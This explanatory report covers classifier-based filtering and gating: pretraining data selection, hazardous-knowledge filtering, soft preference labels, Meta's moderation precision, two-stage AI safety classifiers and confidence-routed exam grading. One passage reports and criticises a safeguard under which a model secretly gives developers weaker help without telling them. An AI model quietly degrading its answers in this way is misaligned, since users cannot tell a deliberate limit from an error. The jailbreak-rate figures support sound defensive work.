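Sampling helped most when the criterion was a poor guide to what the model needed. Taking the documents rated highest for writing style was worse than choosing at random, but sampling by the same ratings did no harm. Educational value was a good criterion, and the two methods had the same average accuracy with it, but sampling improved all ten tasks while taking the top documents made three of them worse. The perplexity results favour sampling partly because the test text came from the same mixture as the original collection.

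Wettig and colleagues point out that sampling in this way is a form of reward-weighted training, which did badly in Korbak and colleagues' experiments. The results probably differ because the goals do. Somewhat reducing the share of poor text in the training data can make a model more capable, but a model trained on a somewhat smaller share of toxic text still learns to write toxic text.

Hard thresholds can also work well. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several model-based filters and got the best results from a simple text classifier, keeping only documents that scored above a fixed percentile.

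### What happens to a group that the classifier underrates

Wettig and colleagues also applied their ratings to web pages with known topics, regions and author roles, and selected 10% of the pages by each method. If the ratings were unrelated to who wrote a page, about 10% of each group's pages would remain. The table shows what remained when they selected for required expertise.

| Pages associated with | Sampling | Taking the top 10% |
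|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral fellows | 22% | 66% |
| Research associates | 21% | 60% |
| Florists | 7% | 1% |
| The word "momma" | 6% | 1% |

A simple calculation gives similar figures. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve and the classifier underrates a small group by one standard deviation. Taking the top 10% of all pages keeps only about 1% of the group's pages. Sampling 10% with τ at 2 multiplies each of the group's pages' chance of being kept by e^−0.5, or 0.61, so about 6% of them remain. If the classifier underrates the group by enough, a filter removes it altogether, while sampling or weighting only reduces its share.

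This doesn't prove that the ratings were wrong, since a florist's page may take less expertise to understand than a researcher's. But Wettig and colleagues found some clear mistakes. The ratings favoured English despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore language, and some pages got high marks for educational value just because they were about schools.

Conditional training would keep all of the group's pages but put the "bad" label on too many of them. The model would still learn the group's facts and vocabulary, but it would tend not to write like the group when the developer asked for "good" text.

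### Filtering out hazardous knowledge

Some developers want a model never to learn certain things, such as how to make a biological weapon. Neither labeling nor sampling can ensure this, because the model still learns from text labeled "bad" and sampling leaves some of that text in the training data.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered biological threat information out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The full pipeline first flags documents that contain at least two terms from a blocklist, then uses a classifier to remove the flagged documents that score above a threshold. This removed 4.96% of documents in the last part of pretraining. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every flagged document, which was 9.36% of documents in that part and 8.42% in the main part.

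O'Brien and colleagues chose to remove too much rather than too little, because losing a harmless biology article does far less harm than letting a dangerous one through. The same reasoning supports a low threshold for blocking harmful messages. They saw no loss of unrelated abilities in the filtered models, which also resisted attempts to put the knowledge back through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of related text. This was more than ten times better than existing safeguards that developers add after pretraining. But the models could still use dangerous information that someone supplied in the prompt, for example through a search tool.

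### Filtering by token

A document filter keeps or drops whole documents. If an article of 1,000 tokens contains 50 about a banned subject, the filter either loses 950 useful tokens or lets the 50 through. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, score each token separately. They tested two methods, masking and removal, that both keep the model from learning to predict flagged tokens. Masking still lets the model read those tokens, while removal replaces them with a blank marker.

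The experiments used medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, with models of up to 1.8 billion parameters. For the largest model, removing individual tokens reduced performance on medical text as much as cutting training compute by a factor of 7,000, compared with a factor of about 30 for removing whole documents. When both methods reduced medical performance equally, token filtering did less damage to performance on biology, a related subject that the models were meant to retain.

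When Rathi and Radford randomly flipped some of the classifier's labels, even a small rise in the error rate made filtering much less effective. The model learns some medicine from a medical token that gets through, and correctly removing other tokens doesn't undo that. In reinforcement learning, by contrast, correct rewards can outweigh random errors.

Lowering the threshold partly makes up for a weak classifier by catching more of the medical tokens, but it also removes more harmless ones. A large enough model can learn most of the harmless material from what remains, though stricter filtering still reduced performance somewhat in every subject.

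Removing medical tokens from a model's training data did not make it harder to train the model to refuse medical questions. After refusal training, it refused them about twice as often as an unfiltered model, with no notable increase in refusals of ordinary requests. The model trained on filtered documents, by contrast, refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones. Much larger models may behave differently, because they might learn a subject from the few examples that filtering misses.

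### Hard and soft preference labels

A preference label records which of two responses is better. A hard label says that A beats B, and a soft label says that A beats B with a probability such as 0.7. Reward models usually learn from these labels by reducing the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

Here y is the label and p is the model's predicted probability that A is better. If the model predicts 0.7, the hard label (y = 1) gives a loss of −ln(0.7), or 0.357. The soft label (y = 0.7) gives −[0.7 × ln(0.7) + 0.3 × ln(0.3)], or 0.611.

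| Model's prediction | Loss with the hard label | Loss with the soft label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.7 | 0.357 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.105 | 0.765 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 1.389 |

At a prediction of 0.7, the soft label gives a higher loss than the hard label, but that loss of 0.611 is the lowest possible with the soft label, so training leaves the prediction where it is. With the hard label, the loss keeps falling as the prediction approaches 1, so training keeps pushing the prediction up.

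If ten people each gave a hard label, seven for A and three for B, the average loss would also be 0.611. Soft labels therefore matter most when each pair gets only one verdict. If a calibrated judge gives A a 70% chance of being better, rounding this to 1 discards the 30% chance that B is better.

*Constitutional AI* (2022) describes how Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using an AI judge. The judge compared two responses using one of 16 written principles, and its probabilities for the two responses became a soft label. The paper reports much better results with soft labels than with hard ones. The researchers suspected this was because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated.

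When the judge reasoned before answering, it usually committed to one response, giving probabilities close to 0 or 1. Models trained on these labels without a limit gave more extreme responses. Limiting the labels to between 0.2 and 0.8 helped slightly, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 helped more. A label of 0.99 trains a reward model to put the two responses' scores ln(0.99/0.01), or about 4.6, apart, while a label of 0.6 puts them only about 0.4 apart. The narrower limit therefore preserves which response the judge preferred but almost nothing about how strongly it preferred it. The researchers judged these improvements by looking at the responses, so it's unclear how large they were.

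### Allowing for wrong labels

Other methods start with hard labels and assume that a share ε of them are reversed. Several are versions of direct preference optimization (DPO). One of these, cDPO, uses ε to turn each hard label into a soft one (*Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels*, 2026). If ε is 10%, a label of 1 becomes 0.9.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another version, robust DPO, which tries to subtract the effect of the wrong labels:

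loss = [(1 − ε) × loss if A is better − ε × loss if B is better] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose ε is 0.1 and the model predicts 0.7 for A, the labelled winner. The loss is 0.357 if A is better and 1.204 if B is better. Robust DPO gives (0.9 × 0.357 − 0.1 × 1.204) / 0.8, or about 0.25, while cDPO gives 0.44. cDPO stops raising the prediction at 0.9, but robust DPO raises it more strongly than an ordinary hard label would. This offsets the effect of wrong labels, which push the other way, so the average loss is the same as with correct labels.

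The divisor, 1 − 2ε, is Youden's J for a judge that makes both kinds of error at rate ε. Like the correction for a judge's pass rate, the method fails when J is 0. It also assumes that the errors are random and that the developer knows their rate, so it can't correct a judge's consistent bias toward longer answers.

A developer can also filter or weight the pairs. *PORT* (2026) describes Filtered DPO, which drops a pair if a reward model's scores for the two responses are too close, and Dr. DPO, which gives less weight to pairs that are probably mislabeled. *PLC-DPO* (2026) points out that most such methods don't deal explicitly with pairs that have no clear winner. A soft label of 0.5 would suit these pairs, since neither hard label is right.

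### Gating preference pairs

CuratorKIT, an open-source library for preparing training data, applies a gate to both the chosen and the rejected response in a pair (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026). An AI judge scores each response on qualities such as helpfulness and honesty, and the library averages each response's scores. The chosen response must clear a threshold, and the rejected response must fall below it. If both clear it, the library drops the pair because the contrast is too weak to be useful.

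This differs from requiring a minimum gap between the responses, as Filtered DPO does. The table compares a pair gate at 0.7 with a minimum gap of 0.2.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | Pair gate at 0.7 | Minimum gap of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.40 | Keeps | Keeps |
| 0.95 | 0.72 | Drops | Keeps |
| 0.71 | 0.69 | Keeps | Drops |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | Drops | Keeps |

The pair gate ensures the policy learns to prefer responses that are good, not just better than a bad alternative. But it drops the pair with an excellent response and a decent one, which is probably the most useful comparison for a policy that already writes decent responses. It also keeps the pair scored 0.71 and 0.69, even though a tiny scoring error could have reversed their order. A developer could use both rules, or keep more of the pairs and give the close ones soft labels.

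The gate can also build the judge's bias into the data. Suppose the judge scores answers in a certain dialect 0.1 too low. A chosen response that should score 0.75 gets 0.65 and fails. CuratorKIT has an optional step that rewrites the failed response to improve its lowest-scoring quality, then scores it again with the same judge. If the new version passes, it becomes the chosen response, so training may steer the policy away from the dialect and toward the style the judge scores higher. The library records a reason for every rejection, so the developer can check whether one group's answers fail unusually often.

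## Removing, demoting or escalating content in live systems

Social networks and AI chat services judge content while people are using it, so a classifier's mistake immediately affects someone's post or question. Because nearly all of this content is harmless, even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it flags.

Suppose 100 out of 100,000 posts break the rules, a prevalence of 0.1%. A classifier catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless posts. Its Youden's J is 0.89, about as high as that of the best judge in the audits described earlier. But it flags 90 violating posts and 999 harmless ones, so only 90 of its 1,089 flags are correct, a precision of about 8%.

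The platform can raise the threshold or have a second judge check every flagged post. In the table, the higher threshold catches 60% of violations and wrongly flags 0.05% of harmless posts. The second judge has the same error rates as the original classifier.

| Design | Violating posts flagged | Harmless posts flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One classifier | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| One classifier, higher threshold | 60 | 50 | 55% |
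| Second check, independent errors | 81 | 10 | 89% |
| Second check that copies a fifth of the verdicts | 83 | 208 | 28% |

The second check works best when the two judges' errors are independent, because the rates at which they flag posts then multiply, as *Agentic Security* (2026) explains. Both judges flag 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of violations but only 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless posts. If the second judge copies the first verdict on a fifth of the flagged posts, precision drops to 28%. Two prompts to the same model tend to fail on the same inputs, and Kohli's results with a panel of nine judges suggest that using models from different companies may not help much.

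### What a platform can do with a flag

Removal is only one of the possible responses.

| Response | Gate or weight | What the author is likely to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the post | Gate | The post is gone |
| Reduce its distribution | Weight, if the reduction depends on the score | Fewer views |
| Add a warning | Gate with a mild outcome | A label on the post |
| Send it to review | Gate that decides only who judges next | Nothing, unless the reviewer acts |
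| Leave it alone | Neither | Nothing |

Suppose a feed multiplies each post's ranking score by 1 minus the probability that the post breaks the rules. A post with a score of 50 falls to 20 if that probability is 60%, but only to 46 if it is 8%. If the feed instead halves the score of every post whose probability of breaking the rules is above a threshold, it is using a gate with a mild penalty.

Demoting flagged posts instead of removing them doesn't make up for low precision. In the first example, removing every flagged post takes down 11 harmless posts for each violating one. If all the posts would have had equal audiences, halving their distribution still takes 11 views from harmless posts for every view it takes from a violating one. Each author loses less, but the platform also prevents less harm. Demoting posts in proportion to a calibrated score does better, because the posts most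 likely to break the rules lose the most views.

Demotion is also harder to contest, because the author of a post can't tell that it has been demoted. The author sees only that fewer people are reading it, which could just mean that people weren't interested.

Demotions are also hard for outsiders to see. In January 2025, Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, wrote that the company was ending most demotions of posts that its systems predicted might break the rules, and would require more confidence for the remaining demotions. Platformer's *Meta just flipped the switch that prevents misinformation from spreading* points out that Kaplan didn't say which demotions would end. *To Evaluate Meta's Shift, Focus on the Product Changes, Not the Moderation* argues that the changes to Meta's algorithms were the least clear part of the announcement and probably the most important. By comparison,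 the fact-checking partnerships that Meta was also ending in the United States had, by one estimate, produced only 302 fact checks there in January 2020.

### Meta raises its thresholds

In the same announcement, Meta said its automated systems would keep looking for illegal content and severe violations, but that it would rely more on user reports before acting on less severe ones. This roughly fits the calculation for gates, which weighs the harm from each kind of error, since wrongly passing a severe violation does more harm.

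Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes the change to mistaken removals. In December 2024, the company was removing millions of pieces of content a day, and it estimated that 10% to 20% of these actions, excluding those against large spam attacks, may have been mistakes. Meta then turned off the automated systems that made too many mistakes and worked on them. It also gave other classifiers more signals, raised thresholds, and began to require more than one layer of review for some removals.

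Meta had halved its mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and had cut them by more than 75% by its next report, *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025).

Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gave the first worldwide precision figures, reporting that more than 90% of removals on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram were correct. Meta also put its mistakes at less than 0.1% of the hundreds of billions of items people posted. Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* gives Meta's counts for the quarter as more than 36.5 million mistaken removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or over half a million a day across the two platforms.

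Precision has changed little on Facebook since then. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts precision at about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled the number of mistaken removals, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

All these figures depend on Meta's own labelling. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that people label samples of the content the company has acted on, and that sometimes two people label each item and a third settles disagreements. The samples cover most kinds of enforcement but not all.

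A single average can also hide poor results on the most contested kinds of content. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) notes that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam a quarter, but on fewer than 10 million pieces of content for violence and incitement. Suppose it removes 300 million pieces of spam with 92% precision and 8 million violent posts with 60% precision. Overall precision is still 91%, although two in five removals for violence are wrong. Meta measures precision separately for each kind of violation when it counts mistakes, so it could publish those figures too.

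### Fewer removals, fewer mistakes

A platform can reduce its mistaken removals simply by removing less content. EMARKETER's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Meta's removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million in the first quarter of 2024 to 3.4 million in the first quarter of 2025. Its actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million over the same period.

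If 15% of the removals for hateful conduct were mistakes in both years, the number of mistakes would have fallen by 54%, from 1.11 million to 0.51 million, with no improvement in accuracy. These are worldwide totals, and Meta's claim to have halved its mistakes covers only the United States, so we can't tell from them how much of that improvement came from removing less. Meta could cut mistakes by 75% by halving both its removals and the share of them that are wrong.

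The precision figures are better evidence of real improvement, because they don't depend directly on the number of removals. But they are hard to compare with the December 2024 estimate, which excluded large spam attacks, because the later figures probably include a lot of spam. Precision should also rise when any classifier's threshold goes up, even if the classifier is no better at telling good posts from bad ones.

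### What stayed up

Precision also leaves out violating posts that the platform missed. To estimate these, Meta samples what people view and measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating content. It reported little change in prevalence in most areas. The table shows the main exceptions for which Meta's summaries give figures.

| Problem area | Late 2024 | Early 2025 | Q3 2025 | Q4 2025 | Q2 2026 |
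|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violent and graphic content, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% | About 0.09% | 0.19–0.20% | 0.15–0.16% | 0.20–0.21% |
| Violent and graphic content, Instagram | | | | 0.09–0.10% | 0.14–0.15% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Facebook | | | | 0.10–0.11% | 0.07–0.08% |
| Adult nudity and sexual activity, Instagram | | | 0.06–0.07% | 0.09–0.11% | |
| Bullying and harassment, Facebook | 0.06–0.07% | 0.07–0.08% | | | |

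The share of Facebook views that went to violent and graphic content roughly tripled between late 2024 and mid-2026. Higher thresholds explain part of the increase. Meta attributed the rise in the second quarter of 2025 to its changes to reduce mistakes, much of the next rise to new training for the people who label the samples, and the rise in 2026 to real-world events. Detection also mattered, since prevalence fell in late 2025 after Meta adjusted its systems for finding this content. Nudity on Facebook fell after Meta started using large language models to close gaps in enforcement.

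Prevalence depends on the rules as well as on enforcement. Meta changed its hate speech policy in January 2025, and posts that the new policy allows no longer count as violating, however many people see them. Meta also planned to start using AI to measure prevalence in 2026, which makes the newest figures harder to compare with older ones.

Critics see a much larger effect. In March 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate warned in *More Transparency and Less Spin* (2025) that Meta could stop enforcing its rules in 97% of key areas, including hate speech and incitement to violence. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment* that by June 2026 the group had found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's latest summary lists no notable rise in hateful conduct. Both findings could be right, because the number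 of hateful comments can rise sharply while violating content keeps the same share of all views.

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, objected mainly to how the company made the change. The Board expressed concern in *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* that Meta had announced the new policies "hastily", with no public information about any earlier assessment of their effects on human rights. The Board has also found false passes. It overturned Meta's decision to leave up a deepfake containing hate speech against refugees in *AI Video Faking UK Politician's Immigration Views* (2026).

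The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, welcomed part of the change (EFF, 2025). It was encouraged that Meta had recognized how many mistakes automated flagging causes, but hoped Meta would ease restrictions for everyone, not only on contested political topics in the United States.

### AI reviewers and AI appeals

Since then, Meta has started to give AI a larger role. By early 2025, it was using language models to take posts out of the queue for human review when the models classified them, with high confidence, as breaking no rules. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (March 2026) describes a gradual move to letting AI make most enforcement decisions, wherever it does better than the existing system in tests. In an early test on adult sexual solicitation, AI found more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes.

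Meta says that people still make the final decision when someone appeals against losing an account. But Constantin (2026), in *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts*, reports that Meta's AI was deleting accounts by mistake and that often the only way to appeal was through more AI. Both claims could be true if few appeals reach the final decision.

Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian AI Moderation Mistakes Can Happen at Greater Scale* (2026) summarizes similar concerns that several Meta employees raised with the Guardian in November 2026. The employees said that AI often removed harmless content, especially in languages other than English, and that layoffs had cut some review teams by half or two-thirds. Meta replied that in its own tests the newer AI made 13% fewer mistakes than people.

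If that 13% reduction is a rate per decision, the AI system could still make more mistakes overall. It would make 87 mistakes for every 100 that people make on the same number of decisions, so its total would be higher once it handled about 15% more decisions than they did. It may also repeat the same mistake on every similar post.

### Two-stage classifiers in AI chat systems

AI companies face the same base-rate problem, probably with even rarer violations. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the original version cut the success rate of attempts to get around the safeguards from 86% to 4.4%. But it also raised computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

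Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a replacement with two stages:

1. A probe scores every exchange. It reuses Claude's own computations, so it costs almost nothing to run.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a stronger classifier reads both sides of the conversation.
3. The system adds 0.55 times the probe's score to 0.45 times the classifier's score.
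4. If this total passes another threshold, the system blocks the answer.

The probe's threshold can be low because crossing it only escalates a case to the next judge. The final result is a weighted combination of the probe's score and that judge's score, so the probe still influences the result after escalation.

For a month, the company ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 without letting it act on the results. Out of every million queries, the probe escalated about 55,000 to the second stage, which cleared about 99% of them, so the full system would have refused 500. Refusing everything the probe flagged would have produced 110 times as many refusals.

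| System | Computing cost, relative to the earlier system | Serious weaknesses found per 1,000 test attempts | Queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system, separate classifiers for prompts and answers | 100% | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, starting with a small classifier | 27.8% | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, starting with a probe | 3.5% | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

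The saving in computation is the clearest result. Anthropic also reports that the refusal rate fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But when Cunningham and colleagues remeasured the earlier system for this comparison, it refused 0.073% of queries, which makes the drop about 32%. The version that started with a small classifier refused even fewer queries.

The evidence on security is promising but limited. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. The 95% interval for that rate, about 0.0001 to 0.028 per 1,000 attempts, includes the rates for all the other systems.

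The refusal rate also doesn't measure how many refusals were correct. If one query in 100,000 were dangerous and the system caught every one, only 1 refusal in 50 would be correct. That might still be acceptable, because a wrong refusal usually does little harm, while a missed dangerous query could contribute to mass deaths.

Part of the benefit comes from combining judges that make different mistakes. On a stored set of about 7,000 test exchanges, the probe's scores correlated less with the stronger classifier's than two ordinary classifiers' scores did with each other. The probe and the stronger classifier together also stopped more attempts than either did alone.

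### What the cheap classifier misses

A second stage can't correct the probe's false passes, because they never reach it. *WebOverlay* (2026) measures this problem on the harmless task of detecting pop-ups that cover web pages. It puts a low-compute detector in front of a stronger model and varies the detector's threshold over 2,364 pages.

| Pages sent to the stronger model | Pop-ups that reached it |
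|---|---|
| 98.9% | 100% |
| 88.6% | 95.0% |
| 62.6% | 79.0% |
| 36.4% | 60.2% |

Skipping the stronger model on about 10% of the pages meant missing 5% of the pop-ups, and skipping it on most pages meant missing 40%. The researchers recommend running the stronger model on every page when a miss would be serious. A two-stage system can save money without missing many violations only if the cheap classifier scores nearly all violations above most harmless cases. A team can test this before launch by plotting the percentage of cases that would skip the stronger model against the percentage of violations that would be missed.

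The design has worked well where low-compute classifiers can do this. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), from Google, traces it to a 2001 system for detecting objects in images, in which a low-compute layer quickly rejected most of the cases that contained nothing of interest.

NeuralTrust, a security company, describes the safeguards for GPT-5.6, a family of models that OpenAI released in July 2026. A fast classifier first flags conversations about cybersecurity or biology, and a model trained to reason about safety then examines them. A topic filter can work well as a first stage, but it would make a terrible gate because most people who ask about biology are harmless. Another classifier monitors the model's internals and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether to block it, so a mistaken pause delays the user only briefly.

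### A weaker answer instead of a refusal

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a softer response to flagged requests than refusal. If a classifier flags a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the system tells the user. Anthropic deliberately set the classifiers to flag too much so it could release the model sooner. They triggered in under 5% of sessions.

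That figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% of queries above, because one session can contain many queries. If a session has 50 queries and each has a 0.1% chance of triggering a classifier, the chance of at least one trigger is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰, or about 4.9%.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that some users could also see about 60% fewer interventions on cybersecurity. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that the company's users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions. As with Meta's removals, fewer interventions mean fewer mistaken ones, but the percentages don't show how many dangerous requests now get a full answer.

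Changing the classifier's threshold affects everyone, so Anthropic also gives some users a way around it. *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes how the company keeps strong safeguards on Fable but lets organizations doing legitimate security or biomedical work apply for access to Mythos, the same underlying model. Checking who is asking gives the company information that a classifier can't get from the text of a request.

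One of Fable 5's safeguards had the same drawback as demotion. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Ready, 2026) quotes the model's documentation, which says Claude would give less effective help with developing advanced language models, without telling the user or switching to another model. Anthropic expected this to affect 0.03% of developers. Ready, who builds software, objects that a developer who gets a bad answer can't tell whether the model made a mistake or the safeguard limited its answer. A wrongly flagged developer would also have no reason to complain, so Anthropic would learn about fewer of its mistakes.

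### When a live gate is justified

A gate makes most sense when the harm would be severe and irreversible, as when a model helps someone make a biological weapon. Missing a violation is then worse than blocking harmless content, which favours a low threshold. But when violations are rare, a low threshold also means that most flags are wrong, so the gate needs a second check that can clear harmless content without repeating the first judge's mistakes. If that check takes time, the platform can hold the content until the check finishes.

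Even with the independent second check in the opening example, about one removal in nine is wrong. An appeal can correct these mistakes if the post's author knows about the decision and gets an answer while the post still matters. The appeal should go to a person or a model that doesn't share the original judge's weaknesses.

When a platform has neither a good second check nor a working appeal, a warning is usually better than removal or demotion for less serious content. It leaves the post up and, unlike a demotion, shows the author what the platform decided.

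## Sending doubtful cases to a person or a stronger judge

The two-stage systems in live moderation pass a case on when the first judge flags a possible violation, while routing by confidence passes on any case where the first judge is likely to be wrong, whatever its verdict.

If a judge gives one exam answer a 97% chance of being correct and another a 4% chance, a gate on confidence accepts both verdicts, so the first answer passes and the second fails. The gate sends an answer with a 55% chance to a teacher, whereas a gate on the verdict would pass it.

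### When a review is worth its cost

Let e be the chance that the machine's verdict is wrong, c_e the cost of a wrong verdict and c_v the cost of a review. Accepting the verdict costs e × c_e on average. A review costs c_v, if the reviewer is always right. The review is cheaper when e × c_e is greater than c_v, which gives Chow's rule:

hand the case over when e > c_v / c_e

The rule goes back to Chow's *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern recognition.

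When the two kinds of error have different costs, the rule produces two thresholds. The company from the earlier example loses $2 when it wrongly blocks a message and $38 when it passes a harmful one. Suppose a review costs $1. Passing a message with a chance h of being harmful costs 38h dollars on average, which is less than a review when h is below 1/38, or about 2.6%. Blocking it costs 2(1 − h) dollars on average, which is less than a review when h is above 50%. The company should therefore review every message in between, including the one at 12% that it would otherwise block.

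The judge's verdict is least certain at 50%, but that is the upper edge of the range for review, because wrongly blocking a message costs little. Deciding without a review costs the most at the company's original threshold of 5%, where blocking the message and allowing it each cost $1.90 on average. The company should never pay more than that for a review.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If a reviewer is wrong on the same cases with probability q, and every wrong verdict costs the same, the company should hand a case over when (e − q) × c_e exceeds c_v. A reviewer who is no better than the machine on the doubtful cases isn't worth paying for, however doubtful those cases are.

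*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* explains that Chow's rule minimizes the expected loss, but a designer has to use estimated probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule is no longer optimal when those estimates contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. For example, if a judge's fails are less trustworthy than its passes, the confidence threshold should be higher for failing an answer than for passing one.

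### Essay scores as a check and as a contribution

The Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE test for graduate school applicants, was considering similar designs long before language models could grade exams. Its e-rater software scores essays. *Evaluation of the e-rater Scoring Engine* (Ramineni, Trapani and colleagues, 2014) describes check scoring, in which ETS compares e-rater's score with a person's. If the two differ widely, another person scores the essay, and e-rater's score never counts toward the mark. *Implementing a Contributory Scoring Approach for the GRE Analytical Writing Section* (Breyer, Rupp and Bridgeman, 2017) argues for replacing check scoring with contributory scoring, which combines the human and machine scores.

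The table shows how each design handles an error in scoring an essay that deserves a 4. It assumes that a gap of more than 1 point brings in another person and that contributory scoring takes a simple average.

| Human score | Machine score | Mark under check scoring | Mark under contributory scoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.8 | 4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 2.5 | Another person scores it | 3.25 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 4.5 |
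| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Check scoring keeps the machine's errors out of the mark but doesn't correct small human errors. With contributory scoring, half of every error ends up in the mark, whether the person or the machine made it. Neither design helps when the person and the machine make the same mistake.

If the machine scored every essay half a point too high, contributory scoring would raise every mark by a quarter of a point. Under check scoring, the bias would mainly change how many essays went to another person. Breyer, Attali and colleagues (2014) tested this in *A Study of the Use of the e-rater Scoring Engine* by deliberately biasing the software to simulate training it on less able test takers. The need for extra human ratings rose by 5% to 8%, but the final scores agreed more closely with all-human scoring than before, probably because of the extra ratings.

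Both designs still need a person to read every essay. Routing by confidence saves most of that work, but it removes the independent human score used to catch the machine's mistakes.

### Choosing which exam marks to trust

Without a human score for comparison, a grading system needs another way to find suspicious marks. Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, tried several filters on the exams of 296 students at ETH Zurich. OpenAI's o4-mini marked 13,616 answers from images of each page and its rubric. Its marks exactly matched the teaching assistants' marks, which were treated as correct, 64% of the time.

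In earlier studies, AI graders marked correct answers as wrong more often than the reverse. One filter therefore accepts the AI's mark only if it is at least a certain share of the available points, and sends lower marks to a person. This treats a low mark as a sign of low confidence. The table shows errors as a share of the answers whose AI marks were accepted.

| Minimum share of points | Answers accepted | Marked too low | Marked too high | Average error, in points |
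|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 24% | 14% | −0.08 |
| 50% | 47% | 11% | 25% | +0.08 |
| 80% | 28% | 1% | 22% | +0.12 |
| 100% | 27% | 0% | 20% | +0.12 |

The 0% in the last row was guaranteed, since nobody can award more than full marks. The filter is much less effective at reducing marks that are too high. With a minimum of 50%, people regrade more than half the answers. The share of all answers with AI marks that are too low falls from 24% to about 5%, but the share with AI marks that are too high falls only from 14% to about 12%.

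In one case the AI gave full marks for an equation in which the charges didn't balance. Appeals are unlikely to correct marks that are too generous because, as Cvengros and Kortemeyer point out, students rarely complain about points they didn't earn.

Their other main filter looks for surprising marks. It uses item response theory, a standard way to estimate students' ability and the difficulty of questions from a table of results. The expected score of student i on question j is:

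p = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the student's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a measures how sharply the question separates strong students from weak ones. The filter accepts the AI's mark if it is within a set limit of p. Suppose the model predicts that a strong student will earn 90% of the points on a question, and the AI awards 20%. The gap is 0.7, so with a limit of 0.5 the answer goes to a person.

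That limit accepted 85% of the chemistry marks and brought the totals closer to the assistants' totals, but the share of accepted marks that were exactly right stayed at 64%. The filter misses errors that fit the student's record, such as when the AI is too generous to a strong student or too harsh on a weak one.

In *Artificial-Intelligence Grading Assistance for Handwritten Components of a Calculus Exam*, Kortemeyer, Caspar and Horica (2025) used both filters on 342 exams that GPT-5 had marked. To measure agreement, they used R², the share of the variation in the assistants' totals that the AI's totals explain.

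| Filter | Marks accepted | R² |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.85 |
| Gap from the expected score of at most 0.3 | 81% | 0.89 |
| Gap of at most 0.2, and at least 10% of the points | About 30% | 0.95 |

GPT-5 gave partial credit only 8% of the time, so the main effect of the 10% minimum was to send every answer GPT-5 had marked wrong to a person. GPT-5 had graded some of those answers incorrectly. For example, one strong student made a sign error early in a problem and then continued correctly. The assistant gave credit for the later work but GPT-5 did not, and the filter flagged all four of GPT-5's decisions on that problem.

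Cvengros and Kortemeyer also estimated that paying assistants to grade the 296 chemistry exams would cost about $2,250. If the AI handled half the marks, the total would fall to about $1,225, not counting the time to scan the papers.

### How much the AI's own confidence reveals

Language models can also report how confident they are. In *Large-scale AI grading of handwritten physics assessments* (Pathak, Tiwary and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.5 marked 520 handwritten submissions from two stages of India's Physics Olympiad and a university exam. In the second of two grading rounds, the model labelled its confidence in each mark and could flag work for human review. On the national theory exam, its marks differed from the official ones by an average of 6% of the available points when its confidence was high, and 17% when its confidence was medium or low.

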